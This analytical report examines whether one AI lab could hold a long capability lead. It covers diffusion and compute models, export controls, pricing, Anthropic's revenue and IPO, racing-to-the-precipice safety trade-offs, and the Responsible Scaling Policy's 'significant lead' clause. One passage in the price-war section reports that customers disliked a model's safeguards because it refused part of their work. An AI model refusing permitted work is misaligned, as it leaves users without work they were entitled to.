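Chinese models' lag has averaged seven months since 2023, but has ranged from 4 to 14 months. The 14-month lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Epoch AI's calculation uses data to December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3. In the May 2026 data, Kimi K2.5, released about nine months after o3, scores slightly above it, and Kimi K2.6 scores more than 4 points above o3.

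In Gan's equations, the length of a lasting delay depends on how fast the follower's own research moves relative to the leader's. With δ at 0.8, a delay of seven months means the follower's own research moves at 53% of the leader's speed, and a delay of two months, about the gap between the top American labs, means 87%. A different δ would change both percentages, but the rival with the shorter delay would still be much closer to matching the leader unaided.

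*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) offers a separate check. It uses scores from the voting site Arena for 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026, in eight categories including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For 12 developers with enough releases, it compares how far each one trailed the best rival in a category with how much its next model improved there.

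A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The estimate is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. It was strongest among weaker models. The whole field also moved closer to the leader. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the distance from the leader to the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4.

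These results are weaker evidence of copying than they appear, and Raman and colleagues make no causal claim. They adjust for each developer's usual progress in a category and for each category's progress in a given quarter, so the 4.8 points mainly describe where developers improve, rather than how fast they catch up overall. They also found that the pattern reflects a developer's own weak spots rather than unusually strong rivals. A lab that fixes its worst category with its own research would produce the same numbers. The 4.8 points are measured per release, not per year, and can't be used as Gan's δ.

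Arena may also understate differences between the top models, since voters asking everyday questions can't easily tell two excellent answers apart. Whether one lab is well ahead depends on its lead over the second-place developer, and its lead over the 10th-ranked model is a poor guide to that.

Raman and colleagues add a mathematical argument that the gaps between developers can shrink to nothing. The proof assumes that extra investment yields less and less, and that developers keep directing their improvements to where they are behind. The first assumption may not hold if AI systems run the research. If a better model makes the next improvement easier, a leader's returns need not diminish, and the proof no longer guarantees that anyone catches up.

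### Whether one lab could outspend the rest

Outsiders know little about how much compute each lab has. Epoch AI lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Announced deals show that the supply of compute is spread across several companies and that rivals often depend on each other. Besides its TPU deal with Google, Anthropic has a computing partnership with SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, also controls the developer of Grok.

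Available estimates suggest that a large compute advantage does not guarantee even a small lead in capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later. Yet Grok 4 scored lower, at 147.4 to GPT-5's 150.0. Both compute figures are speculative, but they would have to be far off for xAI's use of compute to look efficient.

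Gan's model assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The table uses this assumption and the formula for the settled gap to estimate roughly how much more research compute a lab would need to stay a given time ahead of a rival that is equally skilled and differs only in compute.

| Rate of diffusion, δ per year | For a lasting 6-month lead | For a lasting 12-month lead |
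|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 times the rival's | 2.8 times |
| 0.8 | 2.8 times | 25 times |
| 1.28 (Gan's scenario) | about 8 times | No amount is enough |

The compute advantage a lab needs to hold a one-year lead depends greatly on how fast rivals learn from it. If they learn slowly, less than three times their compute is enough. If they learn at Gan's rate, even owning nearly every chip in the world might not be enough.

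Suppose a lab has the same research compute as its best-supplied rival at the end of 2026 and must build its advantage within four years to pass the tenure test. To reach 2.8 times the rival's compute, it would have to increase the ratio between them by about 29% a year. If the rival's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the leader's would have to grow about fivefold a year instead of fourfold. That is conceivable, especially if the rival ran short of money or chips. To reach 25 times the rival's compute, the leader's would have to grow ninefold a year, which is hard to imagine while Google makes its own chips and has other businesses to pay for them.

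A lab can also free up compute for research by serving fewer customers. In Gan's baseline, a lab at full speed devotes half its compute to making its models more capable and 5% to safety, and uses most of the rest to answer customers' queries. A lab that put 75% into research would have three times the research compute of an equally large rival that put in 25%. But a lab that left too little compute for its customers would struggle to sell a product to everyone, as the claim requires.

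Rivals with ample compute also need to copy less. In one of Gan's variations, a follower starts six months behind, has as much compute as the leader, and learns nothing from the leader's work. It catches up in 4.4 months if the leader pauses, compared with 12 months in the main scenario. It closes the gap faster than the leader opened it because compute has grown since. Among the top American labs, therefore, secrecy would protect a lead only briefly if the leader paused while its rivals kept training.

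### Chips, power and secrecy

Gan counts chips, data centres and electricity together as compute. A shortage of any of them slows research, but it can widen the leader's lead in time only if it spares the leader. A shortage that hits every lab equally leaves the follower's delay unchanged. If both labs in the starting case fell to half speed, the gap would shrink from 5 points to 2.5, but the follower would still be 4.3 months behind.

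American export controls have that effect on Chinese developers. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some operators that already do so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA reports that the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

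Moonshot has been releasing major models about six months apart. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model were still as close to the frontier at release as Moonshot's models are now, doubling the interval would make its best product about three months older on average, and six months older just before each replacement.

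The impact will vary, because Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, expects it to become clear in 2027 whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the American government and labs as clamping down at the same time. Their measures affect different stages of a model's development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on distillation would hurt sooner, mainly in the later training that refines a model between flagships, while limits on rented computing power would hurt the large initial runs that a new flagship needs.

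Gan's simulations suggest that neither measure changes a race much. If the leader stops, cutting the follower's own research speed by 25% lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. If the leader keeps moving, the same 25% cut would raise the delay from 4.3 months to 7, using the illustrative figures from the starting case. Rivals the controls don't reach would stay as close to the leader as before, so the controls could help one American lab break away only if its American competitors had already fallen behind.

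Secrecy, by contrast, can work against every rival at once. A lab can tell fewer employees how its methods work, publish less and hide its models' reasoning from users. If secrecy cut δ from 0.8 to 0.4, the compute needed for a lasting year's lead would fall from 25 times the rival's to 2.8 times, as the table of compute multiples shows. That would make a strict lead more clearly achievable than any other change considered here would.

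But a lab that sells its model has limited control over δ. Financial Express reports that the distillation attacks targeted generally available Claude models. A lab could cut off that source by withholding a model, but the model's lead would then not count, because this report's question covers only released products.

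## What a large lead earns, and how rivals change the incentive

A lab that sells its best model gives rivals something to copy, so it needs a good reason to build and release a product far ahead of theirs. The obvious reason is money, but labs already earn a great deal from leads of two or three months, and it is less clear how much more they would earn from a lead of a year.

### What customers would pay for a better model

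Suppose a job takes a professional one day and costs $800. A company tries an AI model first, and its staff do the job whenever the model fails. It will choose the model with the lowest total of price and expected cost of failures, so the leading lab can charge up to:

highest price = rival's price + (leader's success rate − rival's success rate) × cost of doing the job by hand

The table assumes that the rival charges $20 for an attempt.

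| Leader's success rate | Rival's success rate | Most the leader can charge |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | $100 |
| 90% | 50% | $340 |
| 90% | 10% | $660 |

(These figures leave out the time staff spend checking the results.)

The leading lab can charge hardly more than its rival for routine work, because both labs' models succeed nearly every time, whatever their benchmark scores. A large lead is more valuable on long jobs. If Epoch AI's rough rule still holds, a developer 14 points ahead could sell a model that handles jobs about seven times as long as its rival's model can. For many of those jobs, the customer's only alternative would be its own staff, so the lab could set its prices by comparison with their salaries.

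Large companies could afford to pay much more than they do. More than half of the Fortune 500 are significant customers of Anthropic, but Ben Bajarin of the analysis firm Creative Strategies found that Anthropic makes up less than 0.1% of their expenses on average, and less than 1% even for the ten largest, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s S-1 Draws Reactions*.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 cost twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which cost twice as much as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If an attempt at the $800 job cost $10 with Opus 5.5 and $20 with Fable 5.2, Fable would need to succeed 1.25 percentage points more often to cover its extra cost. If the job cost $2 by hand and the attempts cost 10 and 20 cents, Fable would need to succeed 5 percentage points more often. Opus's failure rate on work that easy is rarely as high as 5%, so Fable can rarely improve on it by that much.

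List prices are only a rough guide to what a job costs, because models use different amounts of text for the same job. Anthropic claims in its IPO filing that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If September's 20% cut in Opus prices is part of that saving, Opus 5.5 must also use about a quarter less text per task. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on professional tasks at 5% of the cost. If that held for ordinary customers, Fable would have very little pricing power on such work.

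Developers who use Vercel have been splitting their work between cheap and expensive models. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that open models processed 13% of the platform's text in April and more than half in August, but Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the spending. Since Claude handled less than half of the text, customers paid at least nearly twice as much for it, on average, as for the same amount of text from other models. They evidently thought some work was worth the premium, though Vercel's customers are software developers, whose work suits Claude unusually well.

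The premium on any level of capability disappears quickly. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the investment research company Morningstar that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, halving about every four months. At this rate, performance that costs $100 today would cost about $38 in six months and $15 in a year.

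A lab would value a year's lead because it could sell a new capability alone before competition lowered the price. With a two-month lead, it has to earn most of its money after rivals arrive.

### How much of Anthropic's growth came from better models

Anthropic's annualised revenue, or run rate, projects its recent sales over a full year. It was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and, according to Fortune (2026), $47 billion in May 2026. For months afterwards, higher figures came from unnamed sources, but Anthropic has since filed its own. The latest is $81 billion as of 31 October 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026).

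The quarterly figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), with the first quarter worked out by subtraction.

| Period in 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Annualised, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 19 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 46 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 68 |
| 31 October (run rate) | – | 81 |

General capability explains little of this pattern. OpenAI had the best released model on the ECI throughout the first quarter and for most of the second, yet Anthropic had its fastest growth of the year in the second quarter.

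The mismatch is larger over a longer period. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), which puts OpenAI's run rate in autumn 2026 at about $50 billion. In September, Axios had cited unnamed sources who put it close to $70 billion. On either figure, Anthropic caught up with or passed OpenAI while OpenAI nearly always had the higher-scoring model.

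Anthropic was stronger in the most lucrative field. Mint credits its rise early in the year to advanced models and to Claude Code, a coding tool popular with American companies. Claude Code is a product built around the model, and it lets Claude read a company's software, change it and run tests. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes its growth to demand for its models, wider adoption by businesses, and products such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

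Mihai Criveti, an engineer at IBM, said in February that the real progress was in tools, prompts and agents, while the models themselves were improving only incrementally. IBM, which published his comments, sells software built around models and has a partnership with Anthropic, so this view suits its business. But Anthropic's customer figures fit the view too. Financial Express reports that more than half of the customers that had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the past year used both its developer platform and one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

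Most of the new revenue also came from existing customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning these customers spent roughly nine times what they had a year earlier. Its total revenue over the previous 12 months was about 13 times that of the year before. If both figures cover the same periods and customers, those already buying a year earlier supplied around 70% of the revenue. Many were probably finding more uses for Claude as it improved, and a lab slightly behind its rivals could have benefited from that too.

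Anthropic points out that each new Claude has raised sales and that models less than six months old bring in most of its revenue. But existing customers who move from one Claude model to the next add to that share even if they never compared Claude with a rival model. The figure is therefore better evidence that old models lose their value than that new ones win customers from rivals.

Computing capacity limited how much Anthropic could sell. In the spring, demand for Claude Code was so strong that the service had frequent outages, according to Mint. In the third quarter, Anthropic obtained $5 billion of capacity through short-term deals, which cost much more than multi-year ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that these deals were a main reason for the company's $567 million operating loss. A lab with a much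 better model could face the same problem on a larger scale, because demand would exceed what its reserved chips could serve.

### The price war

By summer, businesses had noticed that their employees' use of AI was expensive and that most tasks didn't need the most advanced model. They moved some of their work to cheap open-weight models from China. Mint adds that some Claude users disliked the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic then had the highest-scoring product on the Artificial Analysis index, but a high score is worth less if the model refuses to do part of a customer's work.

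Growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. thezvi blames customers' dislike of Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, worries about how long Anthropic keeps Fable users' data, and competition from GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that third-quarter sales are seasonally weak. Only some of these factors concern capability, and the quarterly totals don't show how much each one mattered.

October was very different. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, describes a one-month surge. It followed both the release of Opus 5.5 and the 20% price cut, so it is hard to tell how much came from the better model and how much from the lower price. The investor Gavin Baker had expected such a jump, and said the same thing was happening across the AI market, with chip rents rising while the price of models' output fell.

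A 20% price cut leaves revenue unchanged if customers use 25% more. A 90% cut requires ten times the use, and Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks total spending on AI would hold up even then if usage keeps growing at its current pace. So far, then, the price war has not made AI a bad business. But it does mean a lab can increase its revenue quickly by selling a slightly weaker model at a lower price, without first moving far ahead.

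The consultancy Forrester expects Anthropic to take that route with Claude Code, putting cost efficiency ahead of greater capability in the near term. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* also advises companies to resist long contracts and consider using several models. Customers who follow this advice can switch to a new leader within days and leave it just as easily.

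Some of Anthropic's revenue may come from rivals that use Claude's answers to train their own models. Asianet Newsable notes that Anthropic did not disclose in its amended filing how much it earned from such customers. A larger lead would make those answers more valuable to rivals, so these sales could help to shorten the lead.

### Investors' money and the computing power it buys

On 18 November 2026, Anthropic sold shares for $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record. About $79.4 billion goes to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A separate share sale to chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, raised another $26 billion.

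Anthropic did not need a large lead to raise this money. It set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November, the day after releasing Fable 5.2. By the time it fixed the final price, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had cut Fable's lead on the Artificial Analysis index from five points to three, but the shares still sold for $83 and opened at $111.50. Even if investors had expected OpenAI's release, they paid this much for a company whose product was only slightly ahead.

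The money is small compared with Anthropic's bills. Its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing capacity, came to about $895.4 billion in the amended filing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The $417 billion given earlier excluded contracts that Anthropic could cancel or had only planned. EconoTimes gives a slightly later total of $900.9 billion, of which Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

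Anthropic held $131.8 billion at the end of September. Together with the roughly $105 billion from the two share sales, that could pay for about half of the commitments due by the end of 2030. Most of the rest has to come from customers. From the end of September, the commitments average about $106 billion a year, which is more than the October run rate.

Revenue can pay for a lot of research, because serving one more customer is cheap. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor, put Anthropic's gross margin at 85.4%, with some caveats. At that margin, each extra dollar of sales would leave about 85 cents for research, staff and other costs. In 2025, Anthropic earned 63 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the third quarter of 2026, it was earning $1.70, according to PYMNTS.

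Money from a lead in products could help a lab build a lead in research, but some of it also reaches rivals. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. The commitment to Google exceeds the $80 billion that Google planned in June to raise for its own AI build-out. Google also owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so it profits from Anthropic's success while training competing models.

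Anthropic would have to grow much faster than its competitors to outspend them, and its own spending makes one of them richer. OpenAI does not benefit from that spending, and it could run short of money if Anthropic's products stayed better for a long time. Nothing like this happened to either company in 2026.

### Research, recruits and influence

The strongest research motive for being ahead is that a lab can use the model in its own work. Financial Express reports that in September Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. A lab gets this benefit even if it keeps the model internal, so the benefit is a reason to build the best model but not to sell it.

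Anthropic has long given a different reason. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it argues that safety research needs models at or near the frontier, for four reasons:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in models that are nearly as capable as people.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In one of them, debate, two models argue opposing sides so that a person can judge the answer.
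- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models are very dangerous, someone will have to produce convincing evidence of it, which probably means studying them directly.

These are good reasons to avoid falling far behind, but they don't require a lab to be ahead. A safety team could learn nearly as much if its model were two months behind the best rival model as if it were two months ahead. A large lead would help only if it gave researchers more time with a dangerous capability before others had it.

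Anthropic also admits that work meant to improve safety could speed up the spread of dangerous technology. A lab can study a strong model without selling it, as Anthropic did with the first Claude. It used the model mainly for safety research and began to offer it to the public when the gap to other released models had narrowed.

A lab focused on safety may need to sell products to pay for training its models. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an essay from early 2023 based partly on conversations with staff, describes a plan to be one of the "top players" alongside OpenAI and DeepMind. According to the essay, charities could not pay for models at that level, so Anthropic needed investors and customers. Being a major developer would also give it more credibility with governments.

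One reader of the essay asked why Anthropic had to compete with the leading labs if it only wanted large models to study. Money and influence are plausible reasons, but both require being among the leading labs, and Anthropic already is. A year's lead might make governments listen more closely, or make them more inclined to intervene.

There is less evidence on whether a lead attracts recruits. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September, to around 5,300, though it usually did not have the top model on the ECI during that time. Its mission, rising share price or success in coding could explain that growth as much as any lead. A lab a year ahead would probably find hiring easier, but Anthropic managed to hire without being that far ahead.

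### Why level rivals spend more on research

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom, Blundell, Griffith and Howitt, 2005) models an industry with two firms that are either level or one step apart. If they are level, each does research to escape competition. A firm that is behind does research to draw level, but it has little reason to try if competition would destroy its profits once it caught up.

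Suppose there are two labs, and the leader earns $20 billion a year while the follower earns nothing. When the labs are level, their earnings depend on how fiercely they compete on price. Suppose also that each $10 billion of possible gain motivates enough research for one successful step a year on average. Where copying occurs, it lets the follower catch up once a year on average without any research.

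| | Mild price competition | Fierce price competition |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab's profit when level | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Gain from pulling ahead | $12 billion | $18 billion |
| Follower's gain from drawing level | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Average length of a lead without copying | 15 months | 60 months |
| Average length of a lead with copying | 7 months | 10 months |

The dollar figures and rates are invented, but they illustrate how a price war can lengthen leads by discouraging the follower, and how easy copying removes most of this effect.

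Aghion and colleagues tested their model on British companies from 1973 to 1994, using patents to measure innovation. Innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell. The rise was steeper in industries where firms had similar technology, as the model predicts. Most of these companies made physical goods, and their products changed far more slowly than AI models do.

The model rules out large leads by assumption. Whenever the leader advances, the follower automatically copies its previous technology, so the leader can never get two steps ahead and has no reason to try. If a second step let the leader earn $60 billion a year instead of $20 billion, because its AI could replace many days of professional work, the leader would have a strong reason to continue.

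The follower in the model also has to catch up with the leader before it can overtake. AI labs often skip that step and jump past the leader, and a lab that can do so gains the full $20 billion however strongly labs compete on price. The big three have done this repeatedly, so discouragement is more likely to affect smaller developers that are several steps behind. For the big three, the model suggests intense competition in research and frequent changes of leader, unless one of them loses the ability to jump ahead.

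Some people have argued that a close rival slows the leader down. After Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, one defender of the release reasoned that if OpenAI alone had the best model, investors would expect high profits and give it a large sum. If two or three labs had comparable products, investors could not tell who would win and would expect all of them to earn less, so OpenAI and Anthropic might each get a third of that sum. The year before, *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* recorded a simpler version of the argument, in which Anthropic draws away investors and customers who would otherwise have funded OpenAI.

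The 2024 version works only if total investment in the labs is fixed or shrinks. Critics of the earlier version worried that another strong competitor would draw attention to the value of AI and increase investment in all the labs. Later events favour the critics. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026, and OpenAI was valued at $852 billion around then. Nobody can observe how much OpenAI would have raised without Anthropic, but the two companies have clearly not been dividing a fixed sum.

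The argument goes wrong because fierce competition raises the reward for pulling ahead, from $12 billion to $18 billion in the invented payoffs. It does cut the two labs' combined profit when they are level, from $16 billion to $4 billion, as the defender of the release expected. But if investors will pay for a chance at the larger reward, a close rival can make the leader poorer and still cause it to spend more on research.

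### Why close rivals take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system causes no disaster. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.

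A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing. In the example below, the teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.25, meaning its rival could catch up by giving up 0.25 more safety.

| Leader's safety | Rival's payoff if it cuts safety to win | Rival's payoff if the leader wins | What the rival does |
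|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Cuts safety |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Cuts safety |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Either |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Lets the leader win |

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of 0.5 but no more. In general:

leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

A lead of only 0.1 would allow a safety level of 0.2, so the winning system would cause a disaster 80% of the time. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities, which is a concern for the AI industry because public leaderboards provide such information.

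The model implies that a cautious leader uses up its lead by slowing down for safety as much as it can without letting the rival win, so the two finish almost level. Their products might then look close together even if the leader had a substantial lead in capability. The lead would show up in the rankings only if it were larger than full safety required.

Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its models were safe. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so new shareholders can't force them to change course. But the company still has to pay for $69.8 billion of commitments in the next year, and customers who dislike waiting can switch to rivals.

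The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model has one finish and one winner, whereas AI labs release products every few months and a lab that comes second loses only some sales. That should make labs less desperate than the teams in the model. But if they came to believe that the first lab to automate its research would win for good, their situation would be much closer to the model's.

### Timing a release against a rival

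In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other. Opus 4.6 could process very large documents and divide engineering work among several agents. GPT-5.3-Codex ran about 25% faster and could work for long periods with less supervision. IBM describes both companies as racing to win the same business customers.

Neither company could have built a model in response to the other's announcement, so both must have been ready beforehand. One may have timed its release to spoil the other's launch, but the timing could also be chance. If each lab makes a major release every two months, always on a weekday morning in California, about one release in 40 would coincide with a rival's by chance. There have been dozens of releases, so one such coincidence would not be surprising.

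OpenAI's reported "code red" over Gemini 3 Pro, which ended with the hurried launch of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, is better evidence of a deliberate response. A lab that falls behind can evidently release a nearly finished model a few weeks early.

In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made four major releases in ten days. Google had previewed Gemini 4 Carbon in October, so it had probably planned the general release before Fable 5.2 appeared. Anthropic had its own reason to move quickly, because it was about to sell shares.

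A lab's ability to respond to a competitor's lead depends on its unreleased models. If a rival has a model almost ready that is 3 points better than its current product, the rival can cut a new 7-point lead to 4 points within weeks. At the current pace of progress, the leader would have to start 10 points ahead to still have a six-month lead after that release, and 17 points ahead to have a 12-month lead. GPT-4 led by less than 17 points at its launch.

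Frequent competition uses up these reserves. A lab that has hurried out its best model may have nothing to release in response to a rival's next one until it finishes more research. So the best chance for a long lead could come just after a cluster of launches like November's, if one lab had held back a much stronger model.

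## Whether a lab that is ahead would release its best model

A lab with a much stronger unreleased model still has to decide whether to sell it. Anthropic has discussed this decision since before it had a product, and people who heard what it said disagree about whether it made a promise.

### What Anthropic told people before Claude 3

In March 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, interviewed Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. In the interview, *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Dario said the company needed large models for its safety research but shouldn't be "racing ahead" or trying to build far bigger models than other organisations. He wanted to do safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

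Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it can legally put a stated public purpose ahead of profit. Daniela Amodei said that if the company thought a model was unsafe and wanted to study it for longer, shareholders couldn't sue over the money the model might have earned. This legal status makes it easier for Anthropic to withhold a model but doesn't require it to.

Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but held it back until its advantage over public models had shrunk, and had begun to offer it by March 2023. Anthropic's 2023 statement of views describes this decision but does not commit the company to holding back later models. In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

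Dario Amodei seems to have gone further in private. Gwern spoke with him in late October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would sell only second-best ones and wait for someone else to advance the frontier first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, also came away believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Another early investor reportedly got the same impression.

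In early 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. One person then asked the company whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to that person, Anthropic said it had no such policy and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at its release.

Some critics call this a broken promise. Moskovitz and Gwern describe nearly the same policy, and the critics say Anthropic never openly acknowledged dropping it. Others think the listeners mistook a plan for a promise. Some Anthropic employees have said that the company may have generally been trying to stay behind the frontier at the time, but never explicitly committed to it. Neither Dario Amodei's remarks in the interview nor the 2023 statement contains a promise to sell only second-best models.

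The early Claude models fit both accounts. Claude 2 was well behind GPT-4, so Anthropic would have been selling a second-best model whatever it had promised. It is also possible that Amodei meant what he told Gwern in 2022 and gave up the plan a year later without announcing it.

Claude 3 Opus broke the rule Gwern described by slightly beating GPT-4, but its lead was too small to break a rule against going *well* beyond the frontier. Anthropic has never sold a model more than about three months ahead of its rivals', so nobody has seen what it would do with a much larger lead.

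### Release by risk, and the "significant lead" clause

Since September 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the original RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The original RSP also stated that a competitor's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to release one. Under that policy, whether Anthropic could release a model depended on the model's risk, regardless of how it compared with competitors' models.

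Anthropic gave up the unconditional pledge in Version 3.0 of its policy, announced in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The July edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers do not.

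Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the July edition, this appendix includes a scenario called "Anthropic in the lead", which applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will develop one soon. In that case, Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

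A model is highly capable in this sense if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-run research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and looks likely to speed it up further. If a lab pulled ahead by automating its research, its model would therefore meet the definition at about the time the lab's lead became large.

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model that no rival can match for 15 months, and would no longer consider its lead significant once it shrank to three months. (The three-month threshold is an assumption, since the policy gives no figure.) If rivals keep working while Anthropic waits, its lead at release depends on how long the safety argument takes.

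| Time needed for the safety argument | Lead when the model goes on sale | Threshold met |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 13 months | Strict |
| 6 months | 9 months | Loose |
| 12 months or more | 3 months | Neither |

In 2026, Anthropic took about two months to go from Mythos Preview to the general release of Fable 5. A highly capable model would probably take longer. For such models, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends security that would stop even state-backed teams from stealing the model, and controls on the company's staff, including the chief executive.

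Anthropic may not have all of this ready in time. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic set July 2027 as the target for a broad security upgrade, but said it was plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

However, the clause may never apply. Anthropic can't see its rivals' internal models, so it will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell. The company can also rewrite the policy, which it revised four times between February and July 2026. Conversely, Anthropic notes on its page of policy updates that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

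Outside that scenario, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. They may argue that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose it. If they rely heavily on that argument, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the directors.

The argument, which the 2023 policy ruled out altogether, is easier to make for a model that is level with its rivals than for one that is a year ahead. The newer policy therefore makes a model somewhat easier to justify when its lead is smaller, which is closer to what Gwern thought he had heard in 2022 than the 2023 policy was.

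Readers also disagreed about whether Version 3.0 broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily read the earlier policy as a pledge to pause even if other developers did not, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. He adds that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. One reader replied by quoting an older description of such commitments, which included a promise to delay "if needed" and, in the quoted passage, no exception in case rivals carried on.

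GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, gives another of Anthropic's reasons for the change. The old policy gave a company a reason not to declare that its model had passed a threshold, because doing so would require expensive safeguards or even a pause. Some of this problem remains under the new clause, because Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant.

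Twice, outsiders have understood Anthropic to be making a commitment, and people at the company have later described something looser. Its current policy is therefore a weak guide to what it would do with a large lead in 2030, and its conduct is a better one.

### How far internal models run ahead of products

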